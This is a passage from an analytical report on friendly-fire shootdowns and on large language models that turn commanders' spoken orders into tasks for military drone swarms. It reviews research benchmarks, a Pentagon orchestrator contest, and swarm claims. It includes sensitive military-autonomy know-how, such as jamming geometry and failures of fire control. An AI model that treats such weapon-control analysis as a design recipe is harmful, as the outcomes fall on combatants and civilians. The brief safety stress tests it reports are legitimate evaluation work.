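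If Eyer is right, at least three people had the correct answer before the jet was lost, much as one sailor on the Vincennes had seen in 1988 that the airliner was climbing. The official findings are consistent with this. According to the Washington Times (2025), the report found "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake.

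Eyer puts more weight on the software. He says Mode 5 replies, electronic warfare reports and Link 16 position reports from aircraft tended to get stuck in the program that connects the IFF to the rest of the Aegis system. Nobody had told the crew about these faults, and he thinks together they made the shootdown inevitable.

The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failures contributed to the incident, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the IFF and radar faults. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis.

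"Inevitable" is still too strong. The software may explain why the jets appeared as unknown, but the crew had other evidence, and the second launch came after the first missile had exploded. The sailors also didn't know that their IFF was unreliable, and no software was needed to tell them.

The Navy replaced Hodges in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and officials have refused to say whom they punished. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk the strike group had built up.

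The record is poor by the standard of the board's 2005 advice. The encrypted query was newer but still unreliable, and Link 16, which should have let the crew cross-check sources, was also failing. There was a plan for the jets' return, but a safe route protects aircraft only if the missile crews know it.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The Gettysburg and its targets belonged to the same navy, but in Kuwait the forces of two countries were defending the same airspace. Three US F-15E fighters crashed there at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely.

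CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of the three jets to Kuwaiti air defenses during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. According to the Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026), Iranian state television claimed, without giving details, that Iran had targeted one of the jets.

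Many people at first suspected a Patriot battery. Within days, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited sources who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, a US official told the Wall Street Journal that a single F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. Another official cautioned that ground-based defences might also have played a part. The official wording is consistent with either account, since fighters are part of a country's air defences.

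Video and the damage to the jets support the theory that a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down. According to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), small missiles probably hit them from behind. Unauthenticated footage discussed in The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) appears to show the Kuwaiti jet attacking at least one F-15E from within visual range. If so, the pilot was probably close enough to identify the aircraft by eye.

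The Kuwaitis had reasons to expect an enemy. One of the Journal's sources said that an Iranian drone had shortly before hit an operations centre in a Kuwaiti port, killing six American soldiers, and that Kuwaiti forces were on alert when their radars detected the jets. Qatar said the same day that it had shot down two Iranian Su-24 bombers, so crewed enemy aircraft were in the region as well as missiles.

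None of this explains why IFF did not prevent the attack. Both types of aircraft carry it, and a fighter's system automatically queries a target when the radar detects it. A pilot who aims a heat-seeking missile without using the radar might skip that step, but nobody has confirmed that this happened. Investigators were expected to check whether the F-15Es' transponders worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned routes and whether the jets kept to them. They would also need to know whether the two sides could communicate by voice or data.

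If one pilot did fire all three missiles, a single mistaken belief led to the loss of three aircraft. The pilot could have reconsidered before each shot, as the Gettysburg's crew could have in the minute between its launches, but a second attack based on the same belief does not independently check the first.

No official finding on the cause of the friendly fire is public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists 81 U.S. aircraft reportedly lost or damaged. It records the three F-15Es as destroyed by friendly fire, citing CENTCOM's statement of 2 March, but does not explain why the friendly fire occurred. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote in late September that the public still had no full explanation of the misidentification.

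The list includes five crewed fighter and attack jets that were destroyed, four F-15Es and an A-10. Friendly fire destroyed three of the five. The sample is small, and all three losses happened on one morning.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected and was in good condition after being rescued, reportedly by an uncrewed boat. Two days later CENTCOM released a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

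CENTCOM said that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had just launched several drones and missiles at commercial ships and US forces in the area. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. A pilot may eject because a missile is approaching, as the Super Hornet's crew did over the Red Sea. CENTCOM has not identified the other aircraft, and its full investigation is continuing, so its account of the cause could change.

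### Comparing the three

| | Gettysburg, December 2024 | Kuwait, March 2026 | Hormuz, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Enough to prevent the shots, according to the investigators | No official timings; the pilot may have been within visual range | Not public |
| Identification | IFF faulty, and the watch did not know | Both types of jet carried IFF; its failure is unexplained | Not public |
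| Shared picture | Link 16 unreliable; ship left out of the strike planning | Not known whether Kuwait had the US flight plans | Not public, though both aircraft were American |
| Decision-maker | The ship's captain; the admiral's staff could have overruled him | Reportedly one Kuwaiti pilot | Not public |
| Official account | Navy investigation, partly redacted | No published cause | Preliminary assessment |

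The gaps in the table limit the comparison. All three incidents happened during or soon after drone and missile attacks, when crews had good reason to expect more. Time pressure may not have been the cause, since the only completed investigation found that the crew had enough time. The Gettysburg's crew needed to know which of their instruments were unreliable, and more time would have helped only if someone had asked about them.

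### Would machines have done better?

People appear to have decided to fire in these cases. This is clear for the Gettysburg, likely for Kuwait, and assumed for Hormuz, where no public information contradicts it. The cases therefore show failures of identification and coordination, but do not measure how autonomous weapons would perform. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* warned about AI before either government had explained how the shootdown happened. If a pilot fired at jets he could see, the case is weak evidence for that warning.

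People who favour more automation can still infer that machines might identify aircraft better. Several people each held part of the evidence that the jets were friendly, and a computer could have combined it without getting tired, changing shifts or hesitating to contradict a captain. It could also have compared the jets' speed with a cruise missile's, since a jet preparing to land normally flies much more slowly.

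Software could help with the gap in radar coverage, too. Suppose a ship loses radar contact with a friendly jet flying at 250 knots and finds a new track three minutes later. At that speed, the jet can be no more than 12.5 nautical miles from where it disappeared, so the computer could mark any new track within that distance as possibly friendly and prompt a second check. But if the track is a missile flying at 520 knots, a 15-second check lets it come about two nautical miles closer.

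The opposite inference is that a more autonomous system would have worked from the same faulty data. Aegis already had an automatic check that should have blocked a shot at a jet giving a valid Mode 5 reply, but according to Eyer the check failed because such replies were getting stuck. A more autonomous system using the same program would also have received unknown tracks during a missile attack. In automatic mode, it might have fired at the third jet, which the crew targeted but spared. In 2003, Patriot's computer made the wrong identification itself.

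More data sources would not necessarily help, because sources that pass through one program can fail together, just as the Navy's boats all lost contact when Starlink went down. The warnings that got through on the night of the shootdown came by voice, from the jets and perhaps from the carrier. A machine that read only the ship's data would have missed them.

The Gettysburg incident better supports the pessimistic inference, at least for a machine that replaced the captain and used the same inputs. The case for automation is stronger for a program that monitors the identification systems and would not need authority to fire. It could count how many aircraft known to be friendly were failing to reply, and warn the crew when a missing reply was no longer good evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

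The Navy could test both inferences by replaying the ship's recordings from that night through an automated classifier, with the IFF and Link 16 faults left in. The classifier would have to hold fire on the three Super Hornets and still shoot in time at the cruise missiles the group destroyed. Without the second requirement, a program that never fired would pass.

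## Orders in plain language to mixed fleets since 2023

On the night the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, the warnings that got through were spoken in ordinary language, which the ship's computers could not use. Software can now act on ordinary language with large language models, programs that learn to interpret and produce language from huge amounts of text. An orchestrator uses such a model to turn a commander's spoken or typed order into tasks for many different vehicles.

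CCAST's commanders picked ready-made tactics from a menu. With an orchestrator, the commander doesn't have to learn the menu, but the vehicles can still do only what is on it. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) tested a system that turns whatever the operator says into one of 13 actions, including inspect, suspend and abort, or "unknown". The language model replaces the operator's words much as Nelson's signal officer replaced "confides" with "expects", but the commander learns of the change only if the software shows it.

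### One order in eight steps

Suppose a commander on the south side of a river has six drones and two ground robots, and says, "Search the north bank, stay off the bridge, be done in twenty minutes." A typical orchestrator would handle the order like this:

1. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text.
2. A language model turns the text into a structured order, a form with fixed fields. Here the action is "search", the area is "north bank", the forbidden area is "bridge" and the time limit is 20 minutes.
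3. Ordinary code checks the form against limits. The area must be on the map and inside the zone where the vehicles may operate, and the vehicles must be able to do the task.
4. A planning program divides the area among suitable vehicles.
5. The software reads the plan back to the commander, in words or on a map.
6. The commander approves, changes or rejects it.
7. The vehicles receive their tasks and carry them out, steering themselves.
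8. The software reports progress and alerts the commander if the plan stops working.

In step 4, suppose the north bank is a strip 2.4 km long and 300 metres wide, or 720,000 square metres. A drone that sees a path 40 metres wide and flies at 10 metres a second covers 400 square metres a second, so one drone would need 30 minutes to search the strip. The flight takes three minutes each way. Two drones would finish searching 18 minutes after launch and be home after 21, while three would finish after 13 and be home after 16. The ground robots can reach the north bank only by the bridge, so the order rules them out.

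### Where the order can go wrong

The speech recogniser might transcribe "avoid the bridge" as "avoid the ridge". If the map shows no ridge, the check in step 3 rejects the order. If it shows one, the order looks valid, and the drones avoid the ridge and fly over the bridge. The software can detect a misheard word only when the resulting order is impossible or improbable.

A place can be unclear even when the software transcribes every word correctly. "The north bank" might mean the whole northern side of the river on the map, only the stretch in front of the commander, or, in a town, a financial bank. The software could ask the commander which one, but a language model that has to fill in a form will often just pick one.

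The model can also supply details the commander left out. "Done" could mean that the search is finished or that the drones are home, and two drones are enough only if it means the search is finished. "Stay off the bridge" could forbid landing on it or flying over it. If the form has a field for altitude, the model has to enter something, and a number it made up looks the same as one the commander gave.

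The read-back is the best chance to catch these errors, but only if it shows how the software interpreted the order. Repeating "search the north bank, stay off the bridge" would reveal a misheard word but not a misunderstood place. A map with the search area shaded would reveal both errors and could mark any details the software had added. Fixed code should draw the map directly from the structured order, because a language model could describe a different plan from the one the vehicles receive.

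With *SwarmChat*, a research system from 2025, the user enters a few keywords, such as "move", "forward" and "patrol", and chooses between four orders that the software suggests. Choosing takes more thought than pressing "yes", so it should be harder to do by habit, although the right order might not be among the four.

It is hard to keep commanders from approving read-backs out of habit when the software is usually right. Suppose the software misinterprets 3 of the 60 orders in a shift, and a commander who studies a read-back notices nine errors in ten. If the commander studies every read-back, an average of 0.3 wrong orders get through. If the commander studies one in three and approves the rest unread, the average is 2.1. Better software makes fewer errors, but it also gives the commander less reason to study the read-backs.

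If the commander takes five seconds to speak, the software takes four to process the order, and the commander takes another eleven to check the map and approve it, the order goes out 20 seconds after the commander starts speaking. That delay hardly matters on a riverbank, but a prepared plan that starts with one signal still suits missile defence better.

### Hearing the order correctly

Ameri and colleagues measured errors in the first two steps. They generated thousands of commands for five drones and three teams, and software spoke them in synthetic voices based on 14 people with 11 accents. They ran each recording through the system both clean and with added noise. In some commands they left out the name of the drone or team, as a busy operator might. They also changed a few harmless commands into similar-sounding dangerous ones, such as "report" into "abort".

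A small language model, running on a local computer, interpreted the transcripts. In one version its instructions told it to correct likely mishearings, so that "drone too" became "drone two". The correction helped considerably, but many errors remained:

| Share of commands interpreted correctly | Clean audio | Noisy audio |
|---|---|---|
| Action, with correction | 91.5% | 84.6% |
| Drone or team, with correction | 75.4% | 70.4% |
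| Both, with correction | 70.5% | 62.9% |
| Both, without correction | 50.6% | 42.5% |

Even with clean audio, three commands in ten had the wrong action or went to the wrong drone or team. Numbers and colours caused many of the errors, because the speech recogniser wrote "won" for "one", "read" for "red" and "blew" for "blue". It also turned "Drone four, zoom" into "Drone person". "Zoom" had the lowest accuracy of the actions, while "altitude" was almost always right, even in noise. Designers of voice systems could pick long, distinctive names for teams and actions, just as navies chose flags that sailors could tell apart at a distance.

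Ameri and colleagues also found that the model confused "abort", which ends the mission and sends the drone home or makes it land, with "suspend", which makes it hover. Better speech recognition would not fix this error. An operator who says "halt" could mean either command. Ameri and colleagues suggest giving the model exact definitions and examples, but a commander in a hurry may not remember which word has which definition.

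They also measured catastrophic failures, in which the system would carry out a critical command such as "abort" by mistake. Correction cut this rate from 0.41 to 0.15 in noise and from 0.32 to 0.07 in clean audio, but the goal was close to zero. Their design requires a person to confirm every critical command, which should stop many of these errors if that person pays attention. For other commands, it asks for confirmation only when the model's confidence score is low. This is weaker protection, since the score can be high when the model is wrong.

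The system might do better in real use than in this test, because some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand, or worse, because nobody in the test was shouting, out of breath or under fire. Ameri and colleagues want to test it with real users.

### Turning the order into a plan

Some researchers have gone further and let language models run the whole mission. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) had six models direct ten simulated drones from plain-language instructions, with nobody intervening during the flight. Each model tried each of three tasks ten times. In the first, the drones had to take up positions, worked out by a planning program, from which their cameras covered a rectangle of 400 by 300 metres. In the second, they had to form a star without colliding. In the third, they had to collect readings from four sensors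 and switch on irrigation if the ground was too dry or the air too hot.

A run counted as a success only if the drones finished the task and then landed with their motors off. Five of the models did as follows:

| Model | Covering an area | Forming a star | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
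| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The sixth, a much smaller model called Qwen3 8B, did poorly throughout and caused the most collisions.

Many failures had little to do with understanding the instruction. In the first task, GPT 5.2 often got the drones to their positions but did not then land them and switch off the motors. In the third task, GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten, yet made the right decision about watering in only four. GPT 5.2 tended to water unnecessarily, while DeepSeek tended not to water when it should have. The decision required comparing two averages with two fixed numbers, which a line of ordinary code would do correctly every time.

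Iannoli and colleagues also repeated the first task without the planning program. Grok's success rate fell from 70% to zero, while GPT 5.2's rose from 20% to 100%. GPT 5.2's rise is misleading because, without the program, a run passed if a single drone took off and landed inside the rectangle without any collisions. Grok failed even this easier test, which is good evidence that some models need a separate planner.

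Ten runs are also too few to establish reliability. A system that succeeds in all ten could still have a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the failures support giving the arithmetic and the landing checks to ordinary code, whatever model interprets the order.

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) treats the language model as an "untrusted commander". The model can request an action, but a separate server checks the request, asks for confirmation of dangerous steps and enforces the boundary of the permitted zone. In over 1,000 simulated flights, eight of eleven models completed at least 90% of six basic flying missions. None of 110 attempts to make a drone leave its zone succeeded, which is still consistent with a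 true failure rate of up to about 2.7%. The server also commanded three real quadcopters.

Long missions were harder. A simple script ran a 37.8-minute mission, which survived a four-minute loss of connection because the server kept track of the mission. When language models supervised the same mission, six of nine trials failed. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute the trouble with multi-step missions partly to their own software, which reported on the whole mission when it had information only about the current leg. The models acted on those reports. In the river search, a message after the first of three strips that the mission was complete could bring the drones home with most of the bank unsearched. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the part of the system that tracks the mission should also report on it.

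### Orders that break the rules

A commander can also give a clear order that breaks a standing rule. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, simulated a military checkpoint with four gates. Ordering every vehicle to the east gate would break a rule that each gate must always have at least one guard. Their software finds the three rules whose wording is closest to the order and gives them to a language model along with the vehicles' positions. A language model is then used again to check the result against the rules before anything moves.

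The smallest of their four models, Gemma-2B, did best, with a 100% success rate and an average delay of 4.17 seconds on a computer without a graphics processor. That suggests a commander's own equipment could run such a check without a link to a distant data centre.

The design has two weak points. A rule against flying near power lines shares no words with "search the north bank", so a lookup based on wording could miss it. The second check uses the same model as the first with different instructions, so both may make the same mistake. *PEACE* (2026) describes a drone system that puts the safety check outside the language model. The check rejects plans that are badly formatted or break a mission rule, and may let the model try again a limited number of times. Code like this can enforce only precisely written rules, and "avoid alarming civilians" is harder to write precisely than a maximum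 altitude.

### Planning for vehicles that differ

Mixed fleets add the problem of deciding which vehicle should do what. In *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026), language models planned port inspections for a simulated team of drones and uncrewed boats, including a search for unauthorised people or vehicles near a crane. Four of the five models wrote correct plans every time, but the fifth, a Llama model, could not produce workable plans for several vehicles. The vehicles successfully carried out 85% to 95% of the four models' plans. Correct plans can still fail once the vehicles start moving, which is a reason to monitor execution as well as check the plan.

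*Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) found a clearer limit in a task where two scouts had to find targets and two carriers had to transport them together to medical bays. A language model giving live orders sent the scouts out sensibly but never managed a joint delivery, even with more time, because it could not keep the carriers synchronised. A human operator had the same trouble with the box-pushing robots in the earlier section, so vehicles that must move together should probably coordinate directly with each other.

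*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a central program that reassigns tasks when something goes wrong, with high success rates in simulation and with real robots. Its tests covered eight models and 22 written scenarios, from border patrol to house cleaning, and the same program worked across them with only a new scenario file. The method ensures that the team completes the task after a failure, but the paper leaves for future work what to do when the task has become impossible. A military commander would need a way to handle that case, because a drone that keeps replanning a search that cannot succeed wastes its battery.

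Orders with more conditions are also harder to plan. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models analyse military missions, cites earlier research in which planning got worse as the number of constraints grew. The river order has three constraints, and a real order might also include radio silence, a reserve of two drones and a friendly patrol somewhere on the bank.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

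The US military wants software of this kind for its mixed fleets. On 13 January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, with up to $100 million in awards. The software should turn voice, text or touch input into instructions for vehicles of different makes (DIU, 2026). Companies had until 25 January to apply. They compete in rounds, and those that fail one drop out.

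Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the autonomous warfare group, wanted people to state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes a sample order from the guidance to companies: hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Because this is a standing order, the software must settle what counts as a "threat" before one appears. If the link has failed by the time something crosses the line, nobody can correct the software's interpretation.

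The guidance accounts for such failures by requiring the orchestrator to work with an intermittent link and to show operators realistically what they can still control, "preventing false assumptions of control". The second requirement would have helped the CCAST commander whose display did not show where his vehicles were, but it is hard to meet. When a vehicle loses contact, the software can show only its last known position and the lost-link rule it should be following.

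OpenAI has a limited role in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition. At least two successful entries included its open model, which companies can run on their own computers, according to *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times. People familiar with the matter said the model would only translate commanders' voices into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or have targeting authority. OpenAI did not submit its own bid. In one entry, Applied Intuition would provide the interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation would handle integration, and Noda AI would supply the software that directs the drones.

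*A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) provides some outside evidence about that model. It tested several open models as planners for an underwater vehicle, five times each on two missions. Only OpenAI's model produced any plans that would have completed the harder inspection, and it succeeded every time on the simpler one. The researchers still judged that planning for the harder mission needed more work.

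Some defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should be limited to translation and should not control how drones behave. This limit is useful because it keeps the model from firing weapons directly. But translating "the north bank" means choosing a piece of ground, and translating "a threat" partly decides what the vehicles will respond to. The limit protects against mistakes in these choices only if the commander sees the translation and has time to correct it.

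TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* names SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI as competitors. Google left the contest after an internal ethics review but gave a lack of resources as its reason, according to a Russian news report, CNews' *В России создано ПО для голосового управления группой БПЛА*.

The contest was supposed to last six months. In a 19 November statement carried by Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Department of War said it would publish the results once the challenge was complete. ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced operators' workload. Until the results are published, outsiders can't tell how often an entry misunderstood an order or how it behaved without a link.

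The department also linked the orchestrator to a wider effort to supply combat units with large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. Newsroom America reported that the department argued capable vehicles would not give US forces an advantage unless troops could use them together.

### Demonstrations, claims and jamming

Several countries have publicised systems that let one person direct a group of drones, but the public evidence for them varies:

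| System | Demonstrated in public | Claimed | Evidence under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auterion, United States | One operator and three strike drones hit three dummy tanks | Control of hundreds of drones | None from the test |
| National University of Defense Technology, China | A massed launch on state television | One soldier directing more than 200 drones | Developers say they tested it under interference, but there is no independent check |
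| CETC, China | A state television video | One person directing 96 drones, which can finish without a signal | None beyond the engineers' statements |
| Unnamed Russian developer | A description to the news agency TASS | Voice control of air and ground vehicles | None reported |

The US test took place at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 8 January 2026. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that troops launched four small drones, and one led the other three to inflatable tanks, where they exploded at almost the same time. A defence official called it the first swarm attack with live explosives on American soil, but did not say whether or how the drones used AI.

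Accounts differ on who chose the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video says the leader drone will identify what to hit. The software company Auterion (2026) says the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while its software handled navigation, formation and the final approach. MEXC's *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*, a repost of a Forbes article by David Hambling, supports Auterion's version, describing the operator clicking on each of the three targets. If so, a person selected every target, and the test provides no evidence about spoken orders.

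Auterion has also run larger groups. Janes reports a swarm of 20 drones in Hawaii in November 2025 and a demonstration in Munich that December with ten drones from three manufacturers. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says the software will scale to hundreds of drones.

Meier also argues that the swarm is hard to jam because the drones are close to each other and the operator is far away. He is right up to a point. If two drones are 100 metres apart and a jammer of equal power is 2 km away, each drone receives the other's signal (2,000 ÷ 100)² = 400 times as strongly as the jammer's. This advantage shrinks as the drones approach a jammer beside the target, and disappears once the jammer is as close as the next drone.

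Meier says that if all communication fails, each drone will still try to hit its target. This is the "continue to attack" rule for a target that a person has chosen. Meier also says that operators can arm and disarm the whole swarm at will, but this works only while a signal gets through.

The Chinese claims are larger and harder to check. According to Asia Society (2026), state television reported on 20 January that one soldier had controlled a swarm of more than 200 drones in a test by the National University of Defense Technology. Particle News' *China Publicizes 200-Drone AI Swarm Controlled by One Soldier* says each launch vehicle reportedly carries 48 fixed-wing drones, so a swarm of that size would need at least five vehicles. DroneXL (2026) called the test a technical milestone that American systems had not publicly matched.

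A launch of 200 drones shows that the vehicles and drones work, but it doesn't show how much the soldier controlled. If the drones followed planned routes, the soldier may have sent only a few signals. Planned routes are still useful against fixed targets. TechRadar similarly notes that drone light shows depend on programmed routes and central control. Stronger evidence would be a record of the soldier's orders, how the swarm responded when a target moved, and how many drones were lost.

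CETC, a large Chinese electronics group, says that one person can control 96 drones. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes a television video in which CETC engineers say the drones can also complete a mission together with no signal and no human control. Both claims could be true if the person controls the drones until the link fails. After that, the person would have no more control over them than a Harpy's crew has after launch.

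The Russian system that CNews describes, citing TASS, resembles the eight steps above. An operator speaks or types an order into an app, and the software checks whether the vehicles can carry it out. It then divides the mission among them and waits for the operator to confirm by hand. Afterwards the operator can follow the vehicles, end the task or give them new targets.

The system waits for the operator to confirm before any vehicle moves. But the developer did not say what the operator sees when asked to confirm. If the screen showed only a list of vehicle names above a confirmation button, the operator would have little chance of noticing that the software had chosen the wrong riverbank.
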